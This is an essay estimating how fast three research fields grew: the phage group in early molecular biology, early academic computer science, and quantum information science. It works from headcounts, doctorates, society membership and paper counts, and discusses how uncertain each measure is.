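The study of viruses that infect bacteria is the easiest part of early molecular biology to count. It grew from two people in 1940 to about 100 in 1958, or 25% a year, doubling every 3.1 years. That average is high mostly because of the first few years, when a handful of recruits could multiply the field's size several times. From 1945 on, the field doubled every four to five and a half years.

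### The phage group

In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, began paying for research that applied physics and chemistry to living things. Warren Weaver, who ran the programme, called this work molecular biology. The programme spanned several older sciences, so its members are hard to identify. The *phage group*, which formed around the physicist Max Delbrück and the biologist Salvador Luria, is much easier to track.

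Delbrück recalled in the preface to Adams's *Bacteriophages* (1959) that research on bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria, had all but died out by the mid-1930s. He saw phages as a way to study the gene because they are among the simplest things that reproduce. Luria thought that in late 1940 he and Delbrück were "probably the only two people" interested in phages from a molecular biologist's point of view, according to a memoir of Delbrück in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993).

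The Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945) allows a rough count for 1945, five years later. The laboratory was at Cold Spring Harbor, near New York, where Delbrück and Luria spent their summers. The report names seven people who had worked on phages there since 1941, two of them at a neighbouring genetics department. Adding Delbrück's two assistants in 1945 and two more phage researchers who were at the laboratory that summer, Thomas Anderson and Alfred Hershey, gives 11. Some of them may have stopped working on phages by then, but the count also omits anyone who never came to Cold Spring Harbor, which is probably the larger error.

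Until 1944 most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so it was hard to compare results between laboratories. Delbrück negotiated what became known as the phage treaty, under which everyone would concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of *E. coli*. This must have helped the field to grow, since newcomers could build directly on others' measurements.

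### How the summer course recruited people

In 1945 Delbrück started a three-week course at Cold Spring Harbor. According to the laboratory's annual report, the number of people who knew the techniques well was "exceedingly limited". Students spent nine half-days on experiments and nine on discussing the results. Applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions.

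The course required mathematics because phage work is largely counting. In a *one-step growth experiment*, which took several sessions, students infected bacteria with phages and took samples at intervals. They spread each sample on a plate covered with bacteria, where every phage or infected cell leaves a clear spot. The number of spots stays level while the phages multiply inside the cells, then jumps when the cells burst. The length of the level stretch shows how long a phage takes to reproduce, and the height of the jump shows the average number of offspring. A physicist could do this experiment within days of arriving, without knowing much biology.

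Six students enrolled in the first year. Four already had doctorates, including a professor of bacteriology, and the other two were a graduate student in chemistry and an Icelandic scientist on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship. Most were trained scientists switching fields. Milislav Demerec, the laboratory's director, had also switched, giving up the fruit fly, the standard animal of genetics, to work on bacteria and phages.

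Physicists came as well. Leo Szilard, already an eminent physicist, took the course in 1947. Jean Weigle, who headed the physics institute at the University of Geneva, joined Delbrück's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) around 1949. The National Academy of Sciences memoir reports that, up to 1953, about as many recruits to phage research came from the physical sciences as from biology. It attributes this partly to *What Is Life?*, a book in which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger speculated about the nature of the gene and made Delbrück something of a legend.

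About 130 people took the course in its first ten years, and at least 30 of them (23%) became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir. If most of the 30 went into phage research, the course supplied up to a third of the people the field gained between 1945 and 1958. Some of them might have joined anyway, since people willing to spend three weeks of their summer on the course were already interested in the subject.

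The other hundred or so students spread the methods without joining the group. Delbrück wrote that many people from related fields took the course and learned to read the phage literature critically, which brought phage research out of its isolation. Counting every student as a recruit would overstate recruitment about fourfold.

### Who belonged to the group

In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied how the group held together. He treated it as the origin of molecular biology and looked for members through connections between scientists instead of job titles. *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) lists four kinds of connection that Mullins used: serious discussion of current research, writing papers together, training a student, and working in the same laboratory.

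As these connections multiply, a field moves through four stages:

1. In a *paradigm group*, two or more established scientists have come to see a problem in the same new way. They may not know each other.
2. In a *network*, pairs and trios discuss their work regularly and begin to recruit. People come and go, and few think of themselves as part of anything.
3. In a *cluster*, members are aware of being a group and outsiders have a name for it. Students gather around a few leading figures at one or two institutions.
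4. In a *specialty*, institutions regularly train people for the field and have jobs that belong to it. The original cluster disperses as its students set up elsewhere.

By these criteria, Delbrück and Luria were at the start of a network in 1940. Caltech, where Delbrück accepted a professorship at the end of 1946, became the centre of a cluster. In 1958 Delbrück wrote that many outstanding laboratories in the United States and France were doing phage research, and by that description the field sounds like a specialty.

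What a head count measures depends on the field's stage. In the network stage, it is likely to measure a circle of acquaintances who talk to one another, and an outsider could easily miss half of them or include people who were only briefly involved. Once the field is a specialty, one can count jobs, so later counts are likely to measure an occupation.

Harvey is not convinced that the model applies widely, because Mullins gave only a few unsystematic examples from outside the phage group. Harvey also points out that a scientist can belong to several specialties at once under this scheme, so adding up the specialties' members would count some people more than once. Mullins thought that most groups never get as far as the phage group did, so its growth rate is that of an unusually successful group.

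### Doubling times up to 1958

In May 1958 Delbrück put the number of people directly engaged in basic phage research at "perhaps 100". Few people were better placed to know, but it is a round guess. From the 11 people of summer 1945, 12.8 years earlier, the growth rate follows from

ln(1 + g) = (ln 100 − ln 11) / 12.8 ≈ 0.172

so g is about 19% a year, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.172 ≈ 4.0 years. The same calculation for the other periods gives:

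| Period | People at start | People at end | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1940 to summer 1945 | 2 | 11 | 45% | 1.9 years |
| Summer 1945 to May 1958 | 11 | About 100 | 19% | 4.0 years |
| Late 1940 to May 1958 | 2 | About 100 | 25% | 3.1 years |

The first row describes the arrival of nine people, so I would not put any weight on its growth rate. It also starts from an unusually strict count. Luria included only people who looked at phages as he and Delbrück did, and left out any bacteriologists who worked on them for other reasons. Delbrück's 100 has no such restriction. The last row has the same problem, but its longer period reduces the error.

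The second row is more useful, but its count of 11 phage researchers in 1945 is probably too low. If there were 20, counting those who never came to Cold Spring Harbor, the growth rate falls to 13% and the doubling time rises to 5.5 years. An error in Delbrück's guess for 1958 would matter a little less. With 11 people at the start, a true 1958 figure of 70 would give a doubling time of 4.8 years, and 150 would give 3.4 years.

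The war also complicates the starting point. Cold Spring Harbor had lent several of its buildings to military research, and in 1945 the association's secretary wrote of a "desperate deficiency of trained scientists". Some of the growth over the next few years was therefore recovery, as people took up research that the war had delayed. A doubling time of four to five and a half years for 1945 to 1958 seems about right, and the slower end is at least as likely as the faster one. That is still two or three times as fast as the world's scientific literature was growing.

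Attendance figures from the same years suggest much faster growth, but they are not reliable counts of members. In June 1953, a symposium on viruses at Cold Spring Harbor drew 272 scientists, according to the zoologist and historian Matthew Cobb (2013). Phage discoveries had begun to interest people who worked on other things, so not everyone who attended was a member of the field. Counting all 272 as members would mean that the field had grown 50% a year since 1945 and then lost nearly two thirds of its members by 1958.

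In 1950, only about 100 people received the first issue of the *Microbial Genetics Bulletin*, a typed newsletter in which the geneticist Esther Lederberg announced the discovery of phage lambda in *Lysogenicity in Escherichia coli strain K-12* (1950). Delbrück counted about the same number of people in phage research eight years later. Bacterial genetics and phage research were neighbouring subjects that shared many of the same people, so adding the two figures would count some people twice, and neither figure alone gives the size of molecular biology.

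### Proxies for the years after 1958

Delbrück's figure is the last headcount used here, and it covers only phage research. The course and the phage meetings provide proxies for the expansion of the 1960s and early 1970s, but neither is good enough to estimate a doubling time for the whole field.

The course ran every year until 1970 and taught well over 400 students in total. It took an average of 13 students a year over the first ten years. If the total was 400, it took about 17 a year over the remaining sixteen, which is growth of 2% a year between the midpoints of the two periods. If the total was 450, growth was 3% a year.

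Molecular biology certainly grew faster than that. The phage course could take only as many students as it had bench space for, and it was no longer the only way into the field. By 1966, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's annual report had a whole section on postgraduate training courses, and the laboratory's main symposium was on the genetic code (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1966). Maloy, in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, traces later courses on bacterial genetics back to Delbrück's. Universities could also teach the methods once the first students had become professors. By 1968, the laboratory was openly worried about whether its summer courses were still worthwhile (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1968).

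The total number of people who had ever taken the course grew from 130 in 1954 to more than 400 in 1970, or at least 7% a year, even though the yearly intake hardly changed. That total includes the three quarters of students who never became phage researchers or bacterial geneticists.

Delbrück's first phage meeting, in 1947, drew eight people. The later ones, held at Cold Spring Harbor every year from 1950 to 1981, drew hundreds. The growth rate depends on when attendance reached that level and on what "hundreds" means, so the rates here are only illustrations that assume 300 people. If attendance reached 300 in 1965, it had grown 22% a year since 1947. If it took until 1981, the rate was 11%, or a doubling every 6.5 years.

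Counts of doctorates, journal articles or members of a professional body would be better proxies for this period, because they cover more than the visitors to one laboratory. They would still depend on who called their work molecular biology, which changed a great deal.

### Who counted as a molecular biologist

By 1958, according to Delbrück, phage research had become so interwoven with genetics, biochemistry, virology and immunology that it was difficult to present as a unit. A biochemist who studied how infected cells make DNA could reasonably be counted in any of three fields.

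The wider name, "molecular biology", was even vaguer. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, quotes a group of British experts who in 1968 described research that explains the structure, organisation and function of living cells in chemical and physical terms. They said that only part of this research had become known as molecular biology, but they did not define that part, and their description of the wider research would fit much of ordinary biochemistry.

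This affects measured growth because scientists can adopt a new name for their field without changing their work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 biochemists and geneticists were already doing what people would later call molecular biology in 1945, alongside the 11 phage researchers. By 1958 there are 100 phage researchers, and the other 300 have adopted the new name. A count by name rises from 11 to 400, or 32% a year, while the number of people doing the work rises from 311 to 400, or 2% a year. The true history was surely between these extremes, because converts such as Demerec did change what they studied.

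Historians also disagree about how central the phage group was. Edgar and Wood, in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life*, write that many of the leading molecular biologists of their day had been students or postdoctoral fellows in Delbrück's group at Caltech. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory made a similar claim for its summer courses. Both institutions were describing their own alumni, and a list of people who became famous is weak evidence of how many others entered the field by other routes. Arun, reviewing Summers's 2023 history in *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group*, takes the book's point to be that establishing the discipline took much more than any single player. If that is right, the phage group may have grown at quite a different rate from molecular biology as a whole.

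When the field began is also unsettled. Weaver's programme would put it in the 1930s, before Delbrück and Luria had met. Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, describes a common view that it began in 1944, when Oswald Avery and two colleagues published evidence that DNA carries heredity in bacteria, and became established in 1953 with the double helix. Counting founders from Avery's paper would add biochemists and medical bacteriologists, and counting from Weaver's programme would add people who studied the structure of proteins. Either choice would raise the early count far above two, which would lower the growth rate unless the late count rose by the same factor.

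## How fast did early computer science grow?

American universities awarded 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966 and 310 in 1985, an average growth of 16% a year, or a doubling every 4.7 years. The growth was uneven. The number doubled every 1.8 years up to 1971, but it was lower in 1982 than in 1976. During that period, companies were hiring many of the students and professors who might have trained the next generation.

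Doctorates are a proxy for the number of academic researchers, the only part of early computing that resembles a research field such as technical AI safety. Programmers and other computing workers were a far larger group. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, had members from both groups. Academic researchers, computing workers and ACM membership grew at different rates, so a figure for one is a poor guide to the others.

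### Computing workers

*Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing* (Misa, 2021) cites a trade magazine's 1971 survey that covered 600,000 computing staff. American universities had awarded 392 doctorates in computer science since 1966, about one for every 1,500 of those workers.

The growth of this workforce is hard to measure because people did not agree on who belonged to it. Curtis complained in *Computer Manpower*, a 1982 report from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), that computing occupations had no agreed core, let alone clear boundaries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics grouped people with very different levels of education under titles such as "programmer" and "systems analyst". Each title covered hundreds of thousands of people, with no way to pick out the researchers.

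Bachelor's degrees are the best available proxy for the field's growth. The National Science Foundation's *Computer sciences degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient* lists 89 in 1966 and 39,121 in 1985, an average increase of 38% a year. The workforce cannot have grown nearly that fast, since most early programmers had trained as something else. Even in 1982, Curtis described the computer professions as "sweeping people up from all disciplines like a giant vacuum cleaner". The degree figures mostly reflect how quickly universities set up courses in a subject that people were already practising.

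### ACM membership

In January 1947 Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's computation laboratory, organised a symposium on calculating machines. He expected about 60 people and got 336. According to *ACM Established to Develop Communication About Computing*, in Communications of the ACM, many attendees had found that they were working on problems other laboratories had already solved, and some wanted an association to keep them in touch. About 57 people attended its founding meeting that September, and 223 had expressed an interest in taking part.

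| Date | Number | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 1947 | 223 | People interested in joining |
| May 1948 | 357 | Members listed with an identifiable first name |
| 1949 | 435 | Members on the roster |
| January 1954 | 1,200 | Members |
| Probably the 1960s | 13,000 | Members |
| October 1985 | 75,000 | Readers of ACM's monthly magazine |

From May 1948 to January 1954, ACM membership grew 24% a year, doubling every 3.2 years. The 1948 and 1949 figures come from Misa's work on old membership rosters, and the 1954 figure from History of Information's *Journal of the ACM*. The 1948 count leaves out people whom the roster listed only by their initials, but this makes little difference, since starting from the full 1949 roster gives 22% to 28% a year, depending on which month of 1949 it dates from.

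The figure of 13,000 comes from *Computation's development critical to our society*, a short piece in ACM's magazine. At the growth rate of the early 1950s, ACM would have reached that size in early 1965. Reaching it by the start of 1963 would imply growth of 30% a year since 1954, while reaching it in 1967 would imply 20%. ACM therefore grew fast for well over a decade, with a doubling time between two and a half and four years.

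For 1985, ACM gives a readership for the magazine instead of a membership total. Some readers will not have been members, so 75,000 is best treated as an upper limit on membership. Growth since 1948 was then at most 15% a year, with a doubling time of at least 4.8 years. Because the period is long, this uncertainty has little effect on the growth rate, which would be 14% if only two thirds of the readers were members.

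The bigger problem is that the kind of person who joined ACM changed. ACM began as a research organisation and took in practitioners in the 1960s, according to *Farewell Address*, an article by a departing ACM president in Communications of the ACM. Anyone interested in its purposes could join until 1966, when it introduced grades of membership. By 1985, 53% of Communications readers worked in programming or company management. The early membership figures are therefore a reasonable though generous estimate of the number of researchers, while the later ones mostly track the computer industry.

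### Departments and doctorates

Purdue University opened the first computer science department in 1962, and the first doctorate from such a department followed in 1965. These dates come from Ptak (2011), a science bookseller, but other historians might choose different firsts.

Doctoral programmes spread quickly at first. The United States had 60 departments that granted doctorates in computer science in 1975 and 77 in 1980, according to the abstract of *Eating Our Seed Corn* (1981), a letter by ACM's president, Peter Denning. *The 1987-8 Taulbee Survey report* (Gries and Marsh, 1989) counted 115, plus 12 in Canada. The number of US departments grew 37% a year from 1962, when there was one, to 1975, though any field that starts from a single department will have a high growth rate at first. From 1975 to 1988 the number grew only 5% a year, about as fast as the world's scientific literature.

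Doctorates are a better measure of how many researchers the field was producing. Adding up each year's doctorates gives a rough estimate of how many people had trained as computer scientists.

| Year | Bachelor's degrees | Doctorates | Total doctorates since 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 89 | 19 | 19 |
| 1970 | 1,544 | 107 | 264 |
| 1973 | 4,305 | 196 | 755 |
| 1976 | 5,664 | 244 | 1,410 |
| 1979 | 8,769 | 210 | 2,032 |
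| 1982 | 20,431 | 220 | 2,702 |
| 1985 | 39,121 | 310 | 3,593 |

The running total of computer science doctorates grew 35% a year from 1970 to 1975 and 12% a year from 1975 to 1985. This total is closer to a headcount than the number of doctorates awarded each year, although it includes people who left research and omits everyone who came from another subject. Like any running total, it barely shows a slowdown. From 1976 to 1982, it nearly doubled even though yearly doctorates fell by 10%.

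NSF also switched sources between its 1978 and 1979 figures, from a survey of degrees that universities had awarded to a separate survey of doctorates, which had previously grouped computer science with mathematics. Education statistics that probably continue the older series show 240 doctorates in 1980 and 248 in 1985, almost the same as in 1976. With those figures, the plateau lasted nine years and the doubling time for 1966 to 1985 is 5.1 years instead of 4.7.

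The best-known alternative is the *Taulbee Survey*, an annual survey of departments that grant doctorates in computer science, named after Orrin Taulbee of the University of Pittsburgh. The National Academies' *Computing the Future* sets it beside three other sources, which disagree considerably:

| Source | 1981 | 1985 | 1989 | Annual growth, 1981 to 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 232 | 310 | 612 | 13% |
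| National Center for Education Statistics | 252 | 248 | 538 | 10% |
| National Research Council | 248 | 264 | 531 | 10% |
| Taulbee Survey | 230 | 326 | 625 | 13% |

The counts differ partly because the sources define computer science differently. The first two include information science, while the Taulbee Survey excludes it but includes Canada. In 1985 the highest count was 31% above the lowest, even though all four sources counted doctorates, which are much easier to define than researchers.

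The main series grew at the following rates. The fastest stretch for each covers five years, except for ACM, where the dates depend on which counts are available.

| Series | Fastest stretch | Doubling time | Whole period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degrees (a proxy for computing workers) | 1966 to 1971 | 1.1 years | 1966 to 1985 | 2.2 years |
| ACM members | 1948 to 1954 | 3.2 years | 1948 to 1985 | At least 4.8 years |
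| Doctorates per year, NSF | 1966 to 1971 | 1.8 years | 1966 to 1985 | 4.7 years |
| Doctorates per year, Taulbee Survey | 1984 to 1989 | 3.9 years | 1981 to 1989 | 5.5 years |

ACM may have grown even faster between 1954 and the 1960s, depending on the date of the 13,000 figure. The early growth rate for doctorates is also sensitive to small counting errors, because it starts from only 19 people. If six more people had earned a computer science doctorate under another name in 1966, the doubling time for the next five years would be 2.1 years instead of 1.8.

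### Computer scientists before computer science

Some people came to early computing from other fields. Grace Hopper, who did pioneering work on programming languages, and Gertrude Blanch, who had organised a large wartime computing project, both had doctorates in mathematics. Samuel Caldwell, who called for the association that became ACM, was a professor of electrical engineering. According to Misa, early computing drew most heavily on engineering, physics and mathematics.

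It was often unclear whether a piece of work belonged to computing. ACM's first conference, in December 1947, had 13 papers. John von Neumann spoke on how to write programs for the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, a topic that now clearly belongs to computer science. Others used the machine to calculate airflow. Someone who spent the year on those calculations could have been a mathematician, an aerodynamicist or a computer scientist, and only the first two fields had departments in 1947.

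The growth rate depends heavily on who is counted. If the field consists only of people with computer science doctorates awarded from 1966 onwards, and none of them ever left, it grows from 19 people in 1966 to 3,593 by 1985, doubling every 2.5 years. Including 300 people who were already doing the same work in other departments, roughly the attendance at ACM's first conference, raises the doubling time to 5.3 years. Including 1,200 such people, equal to ACM's membership in 1954, raises it to 9.6 years. ACM's members were not all researchers, so 1,200 may be too many, but 300 is not an unreasonably high guess for 1966.

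The problem persisted after the new departments opened. Curtis noted that NSF classified any department with a double name by the first half of the name. It therefore didn't count the departments of "Electrical Engineering and Computer Science" at MIT and Berkeley as computer science departments, even though both were among the best in the subject. The Taulbee Survey did cover departments with computer science in their name, but it missed people who studied computing within a mathematics department or a business school.

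Converts from other fields also made up a good part of the teaching staff. American departments had 805 computer science faculty with doctorates in 1975, according to a report by the heads of the field's doctoral departments quoted in Stanford's *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?* Universities had awarded 1,166 computer science doctorates by then. If half of the recipients had become faculty, a higher share than around 1980, they would have filled about 580 of the posts. The other 220 or so faculty would have had to come from other subjects or from abroad.

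### The shortage around 1980

By the late 1970s, computer scientists were worried that the field could not replace its own people. In November 1978, NSF sponsored a workshop on *experimental* computer science, broadly the building of hardware and software systems to find out how well they work. Bell, Galler and colleagues asked every doctoral department in the country for comments, then set out the workshop's results in *Rejuvenating experimental computer science*, a 1979 report edited by Feldman and Sutherland. ACM's executive committee published a position paper alongside the report that called the situation a crisis.

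Experimental work was especially vulnerable because it needed expensive machines and a lot of staff time but was slow to produce papers. Curtis wrote that universities struggled to judge such work when awarding research money and promotions. Many young researchers found companies more welcoming. In a recollection for ACM (2022), Denning described the crisis as universities losing their systems faculty to industry.

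Companies could afford to hire them. The computer and software industry had revenues of more than $45 billion in 1979, growing more than 15% a year, according to the National Academies. But in an NSF survey of faculty who had moved or considered moving, salary ranked third as a reason, behind poor research opportunities and "institutional disincentives" such as heavy teaching loads, uncertainty about tenure and difficulty getting money to attend a conference.

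Denning's title, *Eating Our Seed Corn*, likens the problem to a farmer eating the grain needed to plant next year's crop. When a company hires a professor, it gains one researcher, but the university loses someone who might have trained a dozen.

The heads of the doctoral departments met at Snowbird, Utah, in July 1980 to discuss the shortage. Communications of the ACM's *ACM president's letter* says that there were 83 such departments in the United States and Canada, 56 of which sent someone. Their report, *A Discipline in Crisis*, gives these figures:

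- Universities in the two countries produced 248 computer science doctorates in 1979.
- Fewer than 100 of those people chose academic careers, and they had more than 650 posts to choose from.
- American faculty with doctorates rose from 805 in 1975 to 837 in 1979.
- Undergraduate demand rose 15% to 20% a year over the same period.

Faculty numbers were therefore growing at 1% a year, a rate at which they would double in 71 years. New departments kept opening, and dividing the faculty counts by Denning's counts of departments suggests that the average doctoral department shrank from about 13 faculty members in 1975 to 11 around 1980.

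The ratio of nearly seven posts to each new academic overstates the shortage at the leading departments. In *Eating Our Seed Corn*, Denning reports that 53 departments had an average of 3.6 posts to fill in 1979–80, half of them to replace people who had left. They filled an average of 2.5, or about 70%. That comes to roughly 130 hires, more than all the new doctorates who went into universities, so many of the hires must have come from other universities, other subjects or industry. Each hire from another university left a vacancy there. The 650 posts also probably included many at colleges that granted no doctorates, which had the most difficulty attracting candidates.

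Industry hiring is a convincing explanation for the flat number of doctorates, because students were still starting graduate school. Master's degrees rose 90%, from 2,603 in 1976 to 4,935 in 1982, while doctorates fell. The CRA, an association of computing researchers, says that significant numbers of students left doctoral programmes for industry. The average time from a bachelor's degree to a computer science doctorate rose from 7.3 years in 1980 to 8.5 in 1985, but the time spent enrolled barely changed. *Computing the Future* suggests that many graduates had worked for a while before returning to study.

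Companies could fill vacancies far more easily than universities could, so the computing workforce kept growing while the research field stalled. An employer could hire a physics graduate and teach them to program on the job, but universities wanted people with doctorates who could do research. A 1982 workshop on retraining mathematicians concluded that even mathematicians would need two summers and a year of supervised teaching, and that this would prepare them to teach undergraduates well, not to do computer science research. Curtis therefore thought that only education had a real crisis, since business was paying somewhat inflated salaries and getting the people it needed.

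The universities' responses tended to make things worse by giving people more reasons to leave. An NSF survey found that 80% of engineering schools had increased teaching loads and 35% reported fewer research opportunities for faculty. Curtis believed these findings applied equally to computing. Many universities eventually limited the number of students instead. In the mid-1980s, Berkeley admitted only students with perfect grades to its electrical engineering and computer science degree.

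Bachelor's degrees in computer science peaked at 42,195 in 1986 and had fallen 42% by 1994. The Stanford history, whose author was running a new department at Wellesley College at the time, attributes the fall to limits on admission and says that students still wanted to study the subject. *Computing the Future* found no consensus on the cause, but some people thought that personal computers had made the subject less mysterious and that students no longer needed a degree in it to get access to a machine. The timing fits both explanations, but the first is stronger because there is direct evidence that departments were turning students away.

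The number of doctorates recovered sooner, partly because NSF and companies paid for better equipment and supported doctoral students, sometimes on condition that they pursue academic careers. *What is experimental computer science* also mentions cash grants and equipment discounts from industry, though it calls them modest. Universities added faculty posts. These measures were slow to take effect, and in 1983 a second report from the department heads still put output at about 250 doctorates a year and demand at five times that. By NSF's count, doctorates rose from 220 in 1982 to 705 in 1990, or 16% a year. The CRA puts the 1990 figure at about 1,000. Its count may be broader, since the Taulbee Survey had begun to cover computer engineering as well.

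## How fast has quantum information science grown?

Quantum information science studies how to store, send and process information using single quantum particles, such as atoms and photons. Its basic unit, the *qubit*, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary bit is one or the other. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer break RSA, a common form of encryption, by finding the prime factors of very large numbers. Nobody had built a quantum computer yet, but the algorithm gave people a practical reason to work on one.

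From 1995 to 2005, the number of quantum physics papers doubled every three and a half years. Growth then slowed, and the number did not rise between 2012 and 2016. Since governments began large quantum programmes in 2016 to 2018, it has doubled about every six years. The number of people in the field probably grew at a different rate from the number of papers.

### Papers posted online

Physicists usually post new papers on arXiv, a free online archive that publishes monthly lists for each subject. The quantum physics list grew 39-fold in thirty years, from 41 papers in *Authors and titles for October 1995* (1995) to 1,606 in *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025). That is 13% a year on average, but the pace varied a lot.

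| Month | Papers on the list | Annual growth since the row above | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 41 | – | – |
| October 1999 | 156 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| October 2005 | 289 | 11% | 6.7 years |
| October 2012 | 582 | 11% | 6.9 years |
| October 2016 | 560 | −1% | – |
| October 2020 | 808 | 10% | 7.6 years |
| October 2025 | 1,606 | 15% | 5.0 years |

Comparing the same month each time matters because counts vary within a year. In 2001, October had 217 papers and the average month had 189, according to *Article statistics for 2001*. The March lists give nearly the same result as the October ones for the first decade, rising from 35 papers in 1995 to 286 in 2005, a doubling every 3.3 years. Totals for whole years also show the slower growth after 2000, rising from 2,268 in 2001 to 3,394 in 2005, according to *Authors and titles for 2005*. At that rate, they would double every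 6.9 years.

Some of the growth in the late 1990s came from physicists starting to use arXiv, whose statistics for quantum physics go back only to 1994. *Theory Like Software*, from a quantum computing theorist's blog around 2005, suggests that most fields had adopted arXiv by about 1996. If only half of the relevant papers were posted there in October 1995, the true doubling time for the first decade would be 5.5 years rather than 3.5.

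The lists also cover all of quantum physics, including topics such as how a hydrogen atom behaves in a laser plasma. Judging by their titles, about 20 of the first 50 papers on the October 2016 list are clearly about quantum information, and another ten or so are borderline. The proportions are similar for the first 50 papers of 2005. Based on these small samples, quantum information seems to have grown about as fast as the rest of quantum physics between 2005 and 2016. It may well have grown faster in the 1990s, when Shor's algorithm was new.

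### Growth after the public programmes

The US government made training a quantum workforce a priority in 2016, according to *The USRA Feynman Quantum Academy* (2025). Two years later, Congress passed the National Quantum Initiative Act, partly to increase the number of researchers, educators and students with quantum training. Seskir and Aydinoglu (2019), in *The Landscape of Academic Literature in Quantum Technologies*, put the American programme and a European one approved the same year at about a billion euros each. They also list national programmes in Canada, Japan, Australia, the UK, Russia and China.

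From October 2016 to October 2025, the number of papers grew 12% a year, doubling every 5.9 years. It rose from 686 in July 2018 to 1,409 in July 2025, which gives a doubling time of 6.7 years. This growth is much faster than in the decade before the programmes, but no faster than the field's average since 1995.

Public money may have helped, since the fastest growth came after 2020, when newly funded students would have begun to publish. But companies were entering the field in the same years. Seskir and Aydinoglu mention IBM, Google, Microsoft, Honeywell and Alibaba, and in 2019 Google announced that its quantum processor had done a calculation that no ordinary computer could do. The public programmes and the corporate interest probably encouraged each other, and paper counts can't separate their effects.

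The most recent jump, from 1,304 papers in October 2024 to 23% more in October 2025, is also hard to interpret. A single year's change can be a fluke, and AI-assisted writing may be inflating paper counts here too.

### Counts based on search terms

One can search a database for words that only people in the field would use, instead of counting everything in a subject. Seskir and Aydinoglu began with terms such as "quantum computing" and "quantum cryptography" and found 40,918 papers. They then asked five specialists to improve the list, which grew to include "qubit", "quantum entanglement" and "quantum biology". Searching with the longer list returned 49,823 articles, 22% more, even though this search left out conference papers and the first had included them.

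Counting papers by search term can exaggerate a field's early growth because its terms are often newer than its ideas. In *20 years of qubits*, Ginsparg (2015) found 29,587 arXiv papers containing the word "qubit". The earliest dates from March 1995, so a count based on that word starts near zero that year, even though Richard Feynman had proposed quantum computers in 1982.

*Quantum technology 2.0* (Scheidsteger, Haunschild and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed growth figures. They found 54,598 papers from 1980 to 2018 on quantum information, computing, communication and measurement. They report that the doubling time lengthened from two years in the period before 2000 to four years in 2000–2011 and seven years in 2012–2018.

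Those doubling times seem to describe the running total of papers, which rose from 26,466 at the end of 2011 to 54,598 at the end of 2018, doubling in just under seven years. The number of papers published each year grew more slowly, from an average of 2,027 in 2000–2011 to 4,019 in 2012–2018, which implies a doubling time of nine to ten years.

| What counts | Years | Annual growth | Doubling time |
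|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum technology papers per year, Web of Science | 1991 to 2010 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| The same, comparing averages | 2000–2011 to 2012–2018 | 7% to 8% | 9 to 10 years |
| Papers per year with "quantum-computing" in the title or abstract, Google Scholar | 1980 to 2021 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Quantum machine learning papers per year | 2015 to 2023 | 44% | 1.9 years |

The number of quantum information papers in Web of Science grew 42-fold from 1991 to 2010, while the whole database only about doubled. The field's annual growth rate there almost exactly matches its rate on arXiv from 1995 to 2005, though the Web of Science data cover twice as many years. This makes it less likely that the arXiv growth was mostly due to physicists adopting the archive.

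The Google Scholar rate comes from *Development of research network on Quantum Annealing Computation and Information* (2022), which fits a single exponential curve

N = a × e^(t/τ)

to the yearly counts. The fitted τ is 5.3 years, the time in which the count grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Multiplying it by ln 2 gives the doubling time of 3.7 years. A single curve over four decades hides any change of pace, and there is evidence of such changes. Ichikawa (2022), in *Bibliometric analysis of topic structure in quantum computation and quantum algorithm research*, identifies three distinct periods in the yearly output from 1985 to 2020.

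Quantum machine learning, a fashionable specialty, has grown faster than quantum information as a whole, so its growth is a poor proxy for the field's. *Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) reports nearly 18 times as many papers in 2023 as in 2015. At that rate, the annual number of papers doubled about every two years, about three times as fast as the arXiv lists suggest for the whole field.

### From papers to people

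Two changes in how researchers publish make it harder to estimate the number of researchers from the number of papers, and they bias the estimate in opposite directions. First, Seskir and Aydinoglu found that the most common number of authors on a paper rose from two to three in 2013. If each researcher still co-authored as many papers a year, the growth factor for researchers was 1.5 times that for papers. That would shorten the average doubling time since 1995 from 5.7 years to 5.1.

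On the other hand, Bettencourt and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to the field and found that, after it took off, the number of new papers grew by a factor of 2.6 when the number of new authors doubled. At that ratio, if papers double every 3.5 years, new authors double in nearly five. A doubling time of three and a half to five and a half years seems reasonable for the number of researchers in the first decade.

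Permanent jobs grew much more slowly, at least for American theorists. *Theory Like Software* counts only four theorists hired by US physics departments in the previous six years. The October list grew by 85% between 1999 and 2005, so students, people on temporary contracts and established researchers who had changed subject must have accounted for much of that growth. The blogger thought departments still suspected quantum computing was a fad and preferred experimentalists, who could do other physics if it faded.

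Conference attendance measures the number of people more directly, although it also depends on where the meeting is held. QIP (Quantum Information Processing), the field's largest conference, began in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998, and recent meetings have drawn nearly 1,000 people. *Highlights from QIP2020*, an attendee's blog post, reports more than 700 attendees in 2020. If the figure of nearly 1,000 is for 2025, attendance grew about 7% a year from 2020.

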